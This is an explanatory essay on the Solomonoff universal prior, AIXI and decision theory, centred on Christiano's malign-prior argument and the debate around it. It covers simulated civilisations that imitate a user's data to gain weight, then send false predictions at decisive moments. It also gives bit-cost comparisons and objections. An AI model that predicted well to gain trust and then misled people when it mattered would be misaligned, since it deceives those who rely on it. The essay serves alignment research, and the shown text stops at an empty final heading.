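# Does anyone use the universal prior to make decisions, and does the malign-prior argument need them to?

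## The universal prior and the decisions it could inform

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits. Every computer program gets a weight that halves with each extra bit of its length, and a string gets the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with it. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and many writers call the distribution the Solomonoff prior. In statistics, a prior is the probabilities someone holds before seeing any evidence, and Bayesian reasoning requires one. Solomonoff's prior covers every pattern a computer could generate, so in principle it could be the starting point for any prediction problem.

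*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the universal prior as combining two old principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham that one should prefer the simplest. The prior keeps all of these explanations and gives the simpler ones more weight. Much of the recent argument about the prior concerns what would happen to someone who used it to make decisions, and that argument depends on details of the prior's definition.

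### Programs, machines and complexity

A program here is a finite string of 0s and 1s that is read by a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows fixed rules and has as much memory as it needs. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of it. A theorist chooses one universal machine to run all programs, which amounts to choosing a programming language. This machine is called the reference machine and is usually written U.

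For prediction, theorists use a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right and never erases what it has written. The output can go on forever, as a history might, and a program need not halt to count.

Once U is fixed, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short loop can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain them. Similarly, the complexity K(m) of a probability distribution m is the length of the shortest program that computes m.

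### The definition

Suppose that someone feeds U an endless run of fair coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ turns up at the start of the flips with probability 2^(−ℓ), since every one of its bits has to come up right. Adding over programs gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where p ranges over the minimal programs whose output on U begins with x. A program is minimal if cutting bits off its end would stop it producing x. Without that condition the sum would count one program again and again, each time with different useless bits at the end. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the same definition in current notation. Usage does vary, though: Rathmanner and Hutter call M the "universal probability" and keep "universal prior" for a weight of 2^(−K)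 on each hypothesis. The two routes lead to the same distribution, up to a constant factor.

Suppose exactly two programs reproduce some data, one 100 bits long and the other 110. The first contributes 2^(−100) to the sum and the second 2^(−110), so the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. This is because, of all the possible sequences of 110 coin flips, 1,024 begin with the shorter program and only one spells out the longer. Treating all inputs alike therefore produces a preference for simplicity without anyone having to add it. Weights also add up, so if 1,024 different 110-bit programs all reproduced the data, together they would have the same weight as the single 100-bit program.

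### Prediction and the bound on error

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning the universal prior on the data seen so far. The probability that y follows x is M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x), a formula that *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* credits to Solomonoff's original paper. Conditioning discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The probability that the next bit is 0 is then the share of the remaining weight on programs that output 0 next. If the 100-bit program continues with a 0 and the 110-bit program with a 1, the probability of a 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If the next bit turns out to be 1, the shorter program is discarded and the longer one has all the remaining weight.

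The hypotheses can also be probabilistic laws instead of single programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* develops this version with slightly different weights. Each law gives a forecast, and the final prediction is an average of these forecasts, with more weight on a law the simpler it is and the better it has fitted the past.

The main reason to take M seriously as a predictor is a property called dominance. For every computable distribution m and every string x,

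M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(m)) · m(x).

The proof uses the coin flips again. With probability 2^(−K(m)), the first flips spell out the shortest description of a machine that computes m. The later flips supply that machine with randomness, and its output then begins with x with probability m(x). *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states the inequality up to a constant factor, to allow for different ways of encoding machines. With or without that constant, if the data follow m, the universal prior always assigns them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that m does, however long the data run.

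A limit on total error follows, and it is easiest to see for data that obey a fixed rule. Suppose a program of K bits generates the whole infinite sequence. That program belongs to the sum for every opening stretch, so M gives each stretch a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is also the product of the probabilities that M gave to each correct bit in turn. A product of infinitely many numbers, none above 1, can stay at or above 2^(−K) only if nearly all of them are very close to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the probabilities M gives to wrong bits, added up over all time, total at most K × ln 2.

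For a 100-bit rule, that comes to about 69. Someone who always guessed the more likely bit would make at most 100 mistakes ever, since each mistake at least halves the product. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a similar result for data that follow a probabilistic law. The expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about K × ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the law.

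Data already seen can greatly tighten the bound on future error. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that endlessly repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on total error is proportional to that complexity. After the image has appeared once, the bound on the remaining error is tiny, because a short program can copy what has already appeared.

These results limit the total error but not when it occurs. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a run of n ones. M gives a 0 coming next a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. The probability is very small after either 1,000,000 or 982,093 ones, but it is higher after 1,000,000, because "print ones up to the millionth place, then a zero" is a short program, while a program with an arbitrary turning point has to specify that point. So a hypothesis that copies a familiar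 pattern up to some easily described moment and then departs from it needs rather little extra program length for the departure.

### Dependence on the machine, and uncomputability

All of these quantities depend on the reference machine. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit, because the machine has the string built in. The disagreement between two given machines is limited, because a program written for one will run on the other with a translator in front of it. If the translator is c bits long, complexities differ by at most c bits and prior weights by a factor of at most 2^c. A 20-bit translator allows a factor of about a million.

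Rathmanner and Hutter regard the extreme cases as a philosophical nuisance. They assume that any two "natural" machines have short translators for one another, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), however, notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), observes that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but suggests that it may be more than a theoretical nuisance in practice. The worry seems fair for decisions, because every decision comes after a finite amount of data, and agreement in the limit does not settle what to believe before then.

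No one can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing whether each program will ever output x, and no general procedure can determine this for every program. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ outputs x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but there is no way to tell how far below it remains. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore treat M as a gold standard for methods that a computer can run, which leaves it unclear who, if anyone, could use the prior itself to make decisions.

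### From prediction to decision

To choose by expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Suppose that someone who trusts the universal prior faces the two programs again, and a stranger offers a bet that pays one dollar if the next bit is 0 and costs 2,000 dollars if it is 1. The expected value is (1,024 − 2,000) / 1,025, a loss of about 95 cents, so the right choice is to refuse, even though the bet would almost certainly win. The 110-bit program holds less than a thousandth of the weight, but it determines the choice because the possible loss is 2,000 times the possible gain.

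In the rest of this discussion, a user is an agent whose decisions depend on the universal prior or an approximation of it. The standard idealised user is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives its rule in one line. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output the observations and rewards. At each turn, AIXI makes the following calculation.

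1. Drop every program that conflicts with the history so far.
2. Weight each remaining program by 2 to the minus its length.
3. Find the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, averaging at each future step over what the environment might return and assuming the best available action at every later turn.

The agent takes that action, observes the result, and repeats the calculation. Anything that shifts weight among the surviving programs can change the expected rewards, and therefore the action the agent chooses.

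Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in any single environment. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the prior, and some universal priors are bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015, which puts heavy weight on environments that give zero reward forever once the agent deviates from some arbitrary policy. An agent with that prior may never deviate, and so may never see the evidence that would refute its belief. The finite bound on prediction error doesn't prevent this, because the agent's forecasts can be perfectly good along the path it does take. Adding deliberate exploration can ease the problem.

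Genewein and colleagues point out that none of the computable environments among AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI itself, because AIXI is uncomputable. Its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations and rewards, and the agent is separate from whatever produces them. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world.

### Three theories of choice

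In AIXI's calculation, an action affects the future as an input to the environment program. Choices become harder to analyse when somebody has already predicted the action. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. Beforehand, a predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), her past predictions were right 99 per cent of the time.

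Causal decision theory recommends the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and is a thousand dollars better off whatever the prediction was.

Functional decision theory recommends that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. This includes the predictor's model of the agent, so a functional decision theorist takes only the opaque box and expects to find the million in it.

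Updateless decision theory grew out of Wei Dai's proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It recommends the policy that is best according to one's prior over all worlds, without first narrowing to the world one seems to be in. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box does better across those worlds than taking both, so an updateless agent takes one.

The second and third theories differ from the first in different ways. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes how an agent works out the consequences of a choice from whether she updates on her observations before choosing. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, emphasizes updating. In its account, an agent following causal decision theory chooses the best act given her present beliefs, while one following the updateless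 theory chooses the best policy given her prior beliefs.

If predictions are right 99 per cent of the time for both kinds of agent, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act she foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the million dollars by being predictably disposed to take one box. Philosophers remain divided. Their disagreement matters for the universal prior because the main worry about using it to make decisions also involves parties who act on predictions of someone else's choice.

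Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some short programs compute whole universes in which civilisations arise. He argued that these civilisations, or simulators, could make their program's output match the data of someone using the universal prior, then alter it when it matters to that user's decisions. If he is right, the universal prior is malign, meaning that once it is conditioned on a user's data, much of its weight lies on hypotheses that simulators steer for their own ends. Since the simulators' motive is to influence users, this raises the question of whether the argument needs real users or would still hold if nobody ever used the universal prior to make a decision.

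## Where the argument assumes a user

Christiano starts with a hypothetical user who builds a camera for an AI in 2020, conditions the universal prior on the stream of bits it produces, and bases economically significant decisions on the resulting predictions. An early follow-up, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a more specific case. A group of people gives sensor readings to an inductor (a machine that carries out Solomonoff induction) and uses it to predict the next bits. Those bits will come from a person who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room. If the inductor predicts well, the group can read that person's conclusions a year early and act on them.

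Both users rely on an honest hypothesis, a program that predicts the data by describing the user's real world and where in it the data arise. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but they don't single out a camera as a special place, so an honest program must also specify the Earth, one device on it, and how that device turns light into bits. Christiano thinks this makes honest hypotheses fairly long, so shorter programs could produce the same bits in another way.

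### From a simple universe to a distorted prediction

The other route begins with a short program that computes a universe. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can produce universes rich enough for life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) roughly estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programs for the Game of Life range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. After adding a starting pattern and a way to read out bits, Xu arrives at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and treats anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes as reasonable. These are guesses, since nobody has shown that such a small starting pattern would lead to intelligent life.

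The program does not have to include a description of life. The universal prior does not penalise running time, so the program can run long enough for a civilisation to evolve and spread. Christiano calls the inhabitants consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences and act on them.

The inhabitants of a universe eventually work out its laws and starting conditions. They can then try describing it in many programming languages and see which ones give a short description. If someone defines a universal prior with one of those languages, this universe will have a lot of weight in the prior, and what its inhabitants do can affect the predictions.

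A program that computes a universe also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading a string of bits out of that universe. In the Game of Life, the rule might record one particular cell at regular intervals. Xu also imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Humans could control that channel, but the rule is so long that it has hardly any weight in the prior. The simulators would look for the shortest rules that read from places they can control. They don't need to know which rule a program uses, because they can send the same message through many channels at once.

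A civilisation may be unable to influence the simplest channels, because a rule that reads a cell from the first moment of the universe will have produced an enormous amount of output before anyone is alive. Xu reports Christiano's reply that honest hypotheses have the same problem, since a program that reads a camera also has to skip the billions of years before the camera existed. Large numbers can have short descriptions, so a late starting time need not add much to a program's length. A rule could also begin reading when some unlikely pattern appears at a certain spot, which would let the civilisation choose when it starts.

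Cole Wyeth is less confident about this in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He credits Abram Demski with noticing that a pointer to a very late time may be too complicated. Wyeth thinks simple fixes tend to hard-code a description of intelligence into the program, which could then use that description to point directly at the user.

The simulators don't need to think about users until the next step. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, quotes Christiano's description of this step. The simulators look across the universes they care about for spots where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They favour versions of the prior that give their own universe a lot of weight, because they have the most leverage over those. Then they pick a spot at random, weighted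 by importance, and send the bits they expect the user there to observe.

For a while, this makes their program an excellent predictor. When a prediction matters to them, they send a false one instead. Christiano expects some civilisations to go on predicting accurately forever, but thinks most would have an agenda. A false prediction eliminates the program if the user later checks it, so the simulators are giving up weight in the prior to influence one decision.

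Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then misleads needs no more code than one which keeps predicting well, because the simulators work out the plan themselves from what they want. Extra bits are still needed if most civilisations would do something else. Suppose that random input bits influence how history goes in the simulators' universe, and that one history in a thousand produces a civilisation that carries out the plan. Selecting those histories takes about 10 bits, which Christiano regards as significant but tolerable.

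### Why imitating users gains weight

Christiano's formal argument compares two probability distributions. Let p be the universal prior for some fixed reference machine, and let q be the distribution of the data that people feed into important decisions made with p. He describes the weighting by importance only informally. One way to write it is to list every place i where someone decides by p, with importance wᵢ and data xᵢ. Then

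q(x) = (sum of wᵢ over places whose data begin with x) / (sum of wᵢ over all places).

Now suppose that the simulators' programs start with a share s of the total weight in p, and that together they give a string x the probability c(x). Conditioning on x changes their share to s · c(x) / p(x). The logarithm of the share therefore changes by log c(x) − log p(x). Averaged over the first n bits that users see, with each string weighted by q, this comes to

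average change = D(q‖p) − D(q‖c).

Here D(q‖m) is the relative entropy, the sum over all strings x of length n of q(x) · log(q(x)/m(x)). It measures how much worse m predicts than q does when the data come from q. It is never negative, so no predictor can beat q on average over these places. If the simulators imitate q exactly, then c equals q, the last term is zero, and their average gain is D(q‖p). If they imitate q imperfectly, they still gain on average as long as c is closer to q than p is.

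Suppose two equally important users, Ann and Bob, have data that begin with different strings, and p gives each string a probability of 1/1,000. Simulators who imitate q give each string 1/2. When Ann conditions on her string, the simulators' share of the weight grows by a factor of 500, for example from one in a million to one in 2,000. (Christiano guesses that their initial share, among programs that do anything interesting, is more than one in a million or one in a billion.) Conditioning on Bob's string would increase their share by the same factor.

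But the honest hypothesis about Ann's camera gives her string a probability of 1, so its share grows by a factor of 1,000. The simulators also cover Bob, so they lose a factor of two relative to the honest hypothesis. Otherwise, if their imitation is exact, they predict Ann's data just as well. With a thousand equally important users, they would lose a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. An average gain in weight is therefore not enough to show that simulators end up with most of the weight. Whether they do also depends on how much longer the honest program is, and on the anthropic update, which is the advantage simulators gain by aiming only at data that users feed into important decisions.

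The definition of q works only if someone, somewhere, uses p to make decisions. If nobody does, there are no places to list, both sums are zero, and q is undefined, so it makes no sense to say that nothing predicts better than q on average across users. One user is enough, because q then describes that user's data.

Christiano's own conclusion assumes a user. He wrote that if we actually use the universal prior to make a meaningful decision, simulators are probably the largest part of it, perhaps by far. We are the user in that condition, so q is defined whenever the condition holds. Later summaries often shorten the claim to "the universal prior is malign", which leaves out the condition and sounds like a fact about a mathematical object. Even when the condition holds, it doesn't follow that the simulators know the user exists.

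### Three different claims about users

Someone who says that the argument assumes a user might mean any of these claims:

- The agent whose decision is in question uses the universal prior.
- Enough agents elsewhere use it to make influencing them worth the simulators' effort.
- The simulators expect such agents to exist.

The simulators act on what they expect of users, whether or not any users exist. They live inside a program whose code and input bits determine everything that happens there, so a user in another universe cannot send them a signal. If every user gave up the prior, the simulators would behave the same way. Their beliefs about users come from their own evidence and reasoning, such as the histories of other civilisations they have simulated.

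Suppose an AI bases all its decisions on the universal prior, but the civilisations in short programs are convinced that nobody would be so careless. They leave their output channels alone, so the AI can use the prior safely. Now suppose those civilisations expect users everywhere, but there are none. They build their transmitters, and their messages take up some of the prior's weight, but no decisions change.

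Whether anyone uses the prior still matters in other ways. An agent who never consults the prior, or anything like it, is safe from distortions in it, however large. The number of users elsewhere determines how much the simulators' effort would achieve, and if the simulators are good at reasoning about other universes, their estimate of that number should be roughly right. But they act on the estimate, which could be too high or too low.

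A commenter replying to Wyeth states formally that a civilisation will reproduce an agent's observations only if it expects this to give it some influence over that agent. Another commenter, under nostalgebraist's post, says that arguments of this kind depend heavily on the details of the hypothetical, and that one has to explain how someone has access to an uncomputable prior, or, if it is an approximation, what kind, and how much others would care about influencing decisions made with it.

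The simulators don't have to use the universal prior themselves. They need to predict what users will observe and to control some part of their own universe, and they could do both with ordinary science and a lot of computing power. Wyeth calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the user's Predictoria, and lists what the argument requires of each. Adversaria has to be simple and has to evolve intelligent life, probably early in its history. That life must care very much about influencing other universes and have the computing power to simulate them, and it may also have to coordinate with rivals. Wyeth doesn't require anyone in Adversaria to make decisions with the universal prior. Predictoria should be computable, and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria.

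In a later comment, nostalgebraist calls the simulators "con men" and the people they want to mislead "dupes", and asks what distinguishes them. If everyone is trying to work out which program they live in, both groups are in the same position. Simulators who sent false signals would use scarce resources to make the world more confusing for beings like themselves, so they need some reason to think that the consequences will fall on others. Christiano's original setup assumes such a reason by placing a user of an uncomputable prior on one side and computable civilisations on the other.

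### Whether simulators can reach the output

A separate objection would apply even if users were common and the simulators knew all about them. In 2021, the AI researcher Michael Cohen accepted that simulators might want this kind of influence but argued that they could not exercise it. He pictured the program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The civilisation exists in the symbols on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its predictions on a separate tape that it can never read, so nothing written there can affect the work tapes. No experiment could therefore show the inhabitants which features of their world the machine is copying to the output tape.

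Cohen argued that guessing wouldn't help the inhabitants much. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally likely machine that runs the same universe and writes a 0. In one of his examples, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, and the inhabitants have no reason to favour any of them. A conspicuously simple spot in their universe is no more likely than anywhere else to determine the output. He thought the most they could do, in case anyone was watching, was to make their whole world develop as they want outsiders to believe such worlds develop, for instance by rewarding virtue.

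Christiano replied with a story from the simulators' point of view. A civilisation that has spread through its universe discovers that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated the intellectual history of a vast number of other civilisations, and knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines a universal prior using something like Turing machines. Its own physics therefore looks like something another civilisation's definition would pick out. The civilisation devotes a tiny fraction of its effort, which still amounts to a billion billion years of work, to studying which output rules it could influence. Then it sends its chosen sequences in every way it can find that takes little effort. It encodes them in extreme high-energy experiments, builds enormous structures and sets up vast numbers of cameras, but never learns whether any of this has worked.

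Christiano argued that the simulators only have to do better than the honest hypothesis, which also needs an unusual output rule. Suppose, using his illustrative numbers, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules read a particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. Simulators who control those events would be wrong about nearly every rule, but the rules they do reach would have 2^400 times the weight of those that read the camera. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading a camera that was simpler than every rule the simulators could exploit.

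The symmetry between 0s and 1s makes a camera's bits just as likely to come out reversed, so it does not help the honest hypothesis either. It also cannot make the simulators' message support the opposite prediction. Suppose that a user has seen 0110 and the simulators want the prior to predict a 1 next, so they send 01101. An output rule that swaps 0s and 1s produces 10010, which conflicts with the user's first observation, so conditioning discards that program and it adds no weight to a prediction of 0. The programs that survive are those in which the simulators happened to guess the rule correctly. This seems a good answer to the claim that ignorance makes control impossible, though it assumes that the simulators know what the user has seen.

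Cohen also disputed the idea that a civilisation could use few resources to act on only a small chance of success. Christiano had suggested that it might decide at random whether to make the attempt, with a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, which would reduce its weight by about 7 bits. Cohen answered that buying a 100-dollar pair of shoes with a probability of 1 per cent reduces the expected price to a dollar, but also reduces the chance of having shoes to 1 per cent. Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. If simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction, and if they halve their weight by acting only half the time, they still control 99.8 per cent.

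The exchange then turned to a different competitor. Cohen pointed out that a program could imitate q without containing a civilisation that has plans of its own. It would search possible universes for important decisions made with the prior and output the data that went into them. Such a program would predict as well as the simulators do and would never turn against the user. He gave rough estimates, in bits, of what each alternative would cost:

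| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilisation guesses a controllable channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to imitate data from important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to mislead users later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Alternative: a program that searches for those data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

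The simulators' route totals 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct search. Cohen later lowered his estimate for guessing the channel to 25 bits, but the direct search is still 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two quadrillion times the weight.

Christiano questioned the comparison, arguing that a program allowed to search through universes could look for a pattern that a civilisation had made in order to be found, then output the message it contains. The civilisation could choose whichever pattern is easiest to describe, so this search should be simpler than one for important decisions. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits compared with his first three rows, but his preliminary view was that the two searches would differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that the two rows about the civilisation's decisions, which total 20 bits, amount to assuming that only one civilisation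 in a million would try to influence the prior. He found that surprisingly low, though not impossible to defend.

Cohen's alternative, a program that searches universes for important decisions made with the prior, would find nothing to copy if nobody made such decisions. The simulators could still go ahead if they mistakenly believed that someone did. Both men's estimates rest only on intuition, and a difference of a few dozen bits would reverse the result.

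Christiano thought the comparison of output channels overwhelmingly favoured the simulators. His main remaining doubt was whether any advanced civilisation would be motivated to try. The users he described reason about the universal prior rather than run all its programs, so a civilisation would have to see its own choice as suitably connected to what a distant user concludes about it. If only a small fraction of civilisations reasoned that way, he wrote, the simulators would have correspondingly less weight, and if none did, the argument would fail.

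## Whether anyone in a computable universe can use the prior

Christiano's story needs both simulators with a motive and someone who uses the universal prior. In August 2024, nostalgebraist argued that there is no suitable user. A civilisation inside a program can do only what programs can do, and no program can compute the universal prior. Suppose that Ann lives in an uncomputable universe, where machines can settle questions that no program can. She can use the true prior, which gives weight to the simulators' programs. But the simulators can't search her universe for important decisions or simulate what she sees, because no program can compute what happens there. If Ann instead lives in a computable universe, the simulators can simulate her, but she must be using a computable substitute for the prior, and nobody has shown that their programs have much weight in it.

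So the simulators can affect the universal prior but can't work out which effects they would like. They can understand the substitute, though they may not be able to affect it. A commenter replied that theorists often analyse an idealised method and then correct for how real methods differ, as computer scientists do when they judge an algorithm by its worst-case running time. The size of the correction needed here depends on what Ann does instead of computing the prior. She might stop an endless calculation early, restrict the programs she considers, penalise slow programs, or reason about the prior without running any programs.

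### Stopping an endless calculation

Ann could run all programs in parallel, and her total for x would rise towards M(x). Another commenter thought this gave a fairly clear sense in which someone could use the prior. nostalgebraist answered that knowing that the total approaches M(x) is little help to someone who can't tell how close it is now.

Predictions are harder to approximate than totals. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a prediction is a ratio of two rising totals, so it can move in either direction, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Suppose Ann's search has found only one program that reproduces her data. It is 110 bits long and continues with a 1, so her estimated probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. Then a slower program of 100 bits finishes reproducing the data and continues with a 0, and the estimate falls to about 0.1 per cent. If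 the search finds a 95-bit program that continues with a 1 a century later, the estimate jumps to 97 per cent.

Ann has to act eventually, so she needs a rule for when to stop approximating. Sterkenburg points out that if a computer can follow her rule, the procedure is just another computable predictor and loses the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive. If no computer can follow the rule, she can't carry out the approximation.

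An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why the guarantee is lost. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the probability the predictor gives each possible next bit, and then writing down a bit with a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, so it is computable, but the predictor never comes to predict it well. After 1,000 bits, the predictor has given the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−1000). The universal prior's probability for the same sequence never falls below 2^(−K), where K is the length of the program that generates it.

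Sampling doesn't help Ann either. Anyone can sample from the universal prior by feeding coin flips to the reference machine and reading the output. But to predict what follows her data, Ann needs samples that begin with those data. If M gives her data a probability of 2^(−100), she should expect to draw about 2^100 samples to get one.

Programs that compute whole universes keep their full weight in the limit, because the calculation eventually counts every program that outputs the data. But such a program adds nothing until it has run through the history of its universe up to the point where it outputs Ann's data. One commenter concluded that someone with our computing power would get exactly zero contribution from programs that simulators control, while someone with vastly more power would get a distribution that simulators had manipulated.

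### Bounding length and running time

Ann could instead decide in advance which programs to consider. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a computable version of the prior that counts only programs of at most L bits that output x within s steps. It also limits the length of the output. The list of programs is finite and each run ends, so a big enough computer can calculate the sum exactly. As the limits grow, the sum approaches M.

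A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers to think about a similar mixture, which treats all strings of N bits as equally likely programs and runs each for at most T steps. Its error bound has the same source as the universal prior's. A program of ℓ bits that predicts well and runs within the time limit appears at the start of a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the strings, so the mixture gives any data at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the program gives them.

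Forecasters often measure error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The mixture's total log loss exceeds the program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the data run. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on any sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any of its members by at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight.

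This guarantee is respectable, but it covers only the programs within the limits. Another commenter objected that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to run. The remaining programs would then be shortcuts rather than descriptions of the world. The first commenter accepted this, since scientists also use approximations and seldom simulate anything from fundamental laws. The second commenter still worried that one of the shortcuts might be a compact reasoner with its own goals. The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so such a reasoner could predict well for years and save its false predictions for the occasions that mattered.

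Under a time limit, a whole-universe program keeps its full weight if the limit is long enough for a civilisation to arise and send its message, and otherwise loses all of it. The same is true of a benign hypothesis that simulates the physics of the user's world, so a short limit removes both.

A long limit takes a great deal of computation. To include every program of 128 bits, Xu's rough estimate for a universe with life, Ann has to run about 3 × 10^38 strings. By brute force, she would have to run each one for as many steps as a civilisation needs. A user like Ann would therefore have far more computing power than the civilisations inside the mixture, which makes it harder for them to simulate her, though they might predict her by other means.

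### Charging for time

A gentler approach is to keep every program but give less weight to slow ones. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior of this kind because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In one simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to output the data has weight

2^(−ℓ) / t,

so that doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length.

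nostalgebraist thinks that practical users would choose something like this. Nobody wants to wait while a program simulates galaxies that have no bearing on the question, and anyone who has to stop early would like the programs they never reach to be the ones with least weight. This creates a difficulty for simulators. They expect people to adopt a procedure because it works well in practice. But a procedure that works well in practice would favour fast programs, and theirs is slow, because it has to compute a universe before it outputs anything useful.

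A commenter replied that not all methods of induction favour fast computation, and gave physics as the counterexample. Exact calculations from accepted physical theories can take an extremely long time, and physicists don't believe the theories any less for it. In the later discussion of Wyeth's post, someone made a similar point about evolution. When biologists compare evolution with rival theories, they consider how simple the theory is and ignore the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

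Both sides seem right about different activities. People who run programs must care about speed, but people who compare theories can prefer the one that is simplest to state, even if it is slow to compute, and then look for shortcuts when they need a number.

The penalty for running time may also be smaller than nostalgebraist's argument requires. Suppose a 128-bit program needs 10^100 steps to reach Ann's data. The penalty is the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 332 bits, so the program has the same weight as a 460-bit program with no time penalty. That is still very short for a program that predicts the data from a camera on Earth, since a faster program that didn't simulate the physics might need to contain many facts about the planet.

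An honest program that computes our universe from its beginning is also penalized for its running time. If the simulators' program takes a million times as many steps, it loses only 20 more bits than the honest one, against the lead of 400 bits in Christiano's illustration of output channels. The simulators' program might even be faster, because the simulators could live in a universe whose physics takes little computation, such as the Game of Life, and use approximations to predict what Ann will see, while the honest program computes every particle. On this version of the speed prior, then, whole-universe programs lose a great deal of weight but could still outweigh the others. They are excluded in practice because nobody has enough computing power to run them.

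### Reasoning without running

Ann can reason about the prior instead of calculating with it. She can use general arguments about short programs to form an opinion about what it would predict, without running anything. A commenter under nostalgebraist's post thought this was the natural reading of Christiano's argument. He pictured an agent with a module that tries to work out which computable universe it is in. The module may never simulate another universe, and could follow the same steps as Christiano's post.

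Of the four ways of using the prior, this one best preserves the simulators' weight. Ann's conclusions are about the true prior, so if she reasons accurately, she would give a slow program its full weight even though she could never run it. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, holds that this kind of abstract reasoning is enough for the argument to succeed.

But Ann gives up every guarantee, because the theorems about error concern a predictor that assigns the right weights, and she has only her opinion about what those weights are. If she overlooks the simulators, they can't influence her, however much of the prior they control. She may also overestimate their weight and change her behaviour because of a civilisation that has almost none.

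### Approximations that never agree

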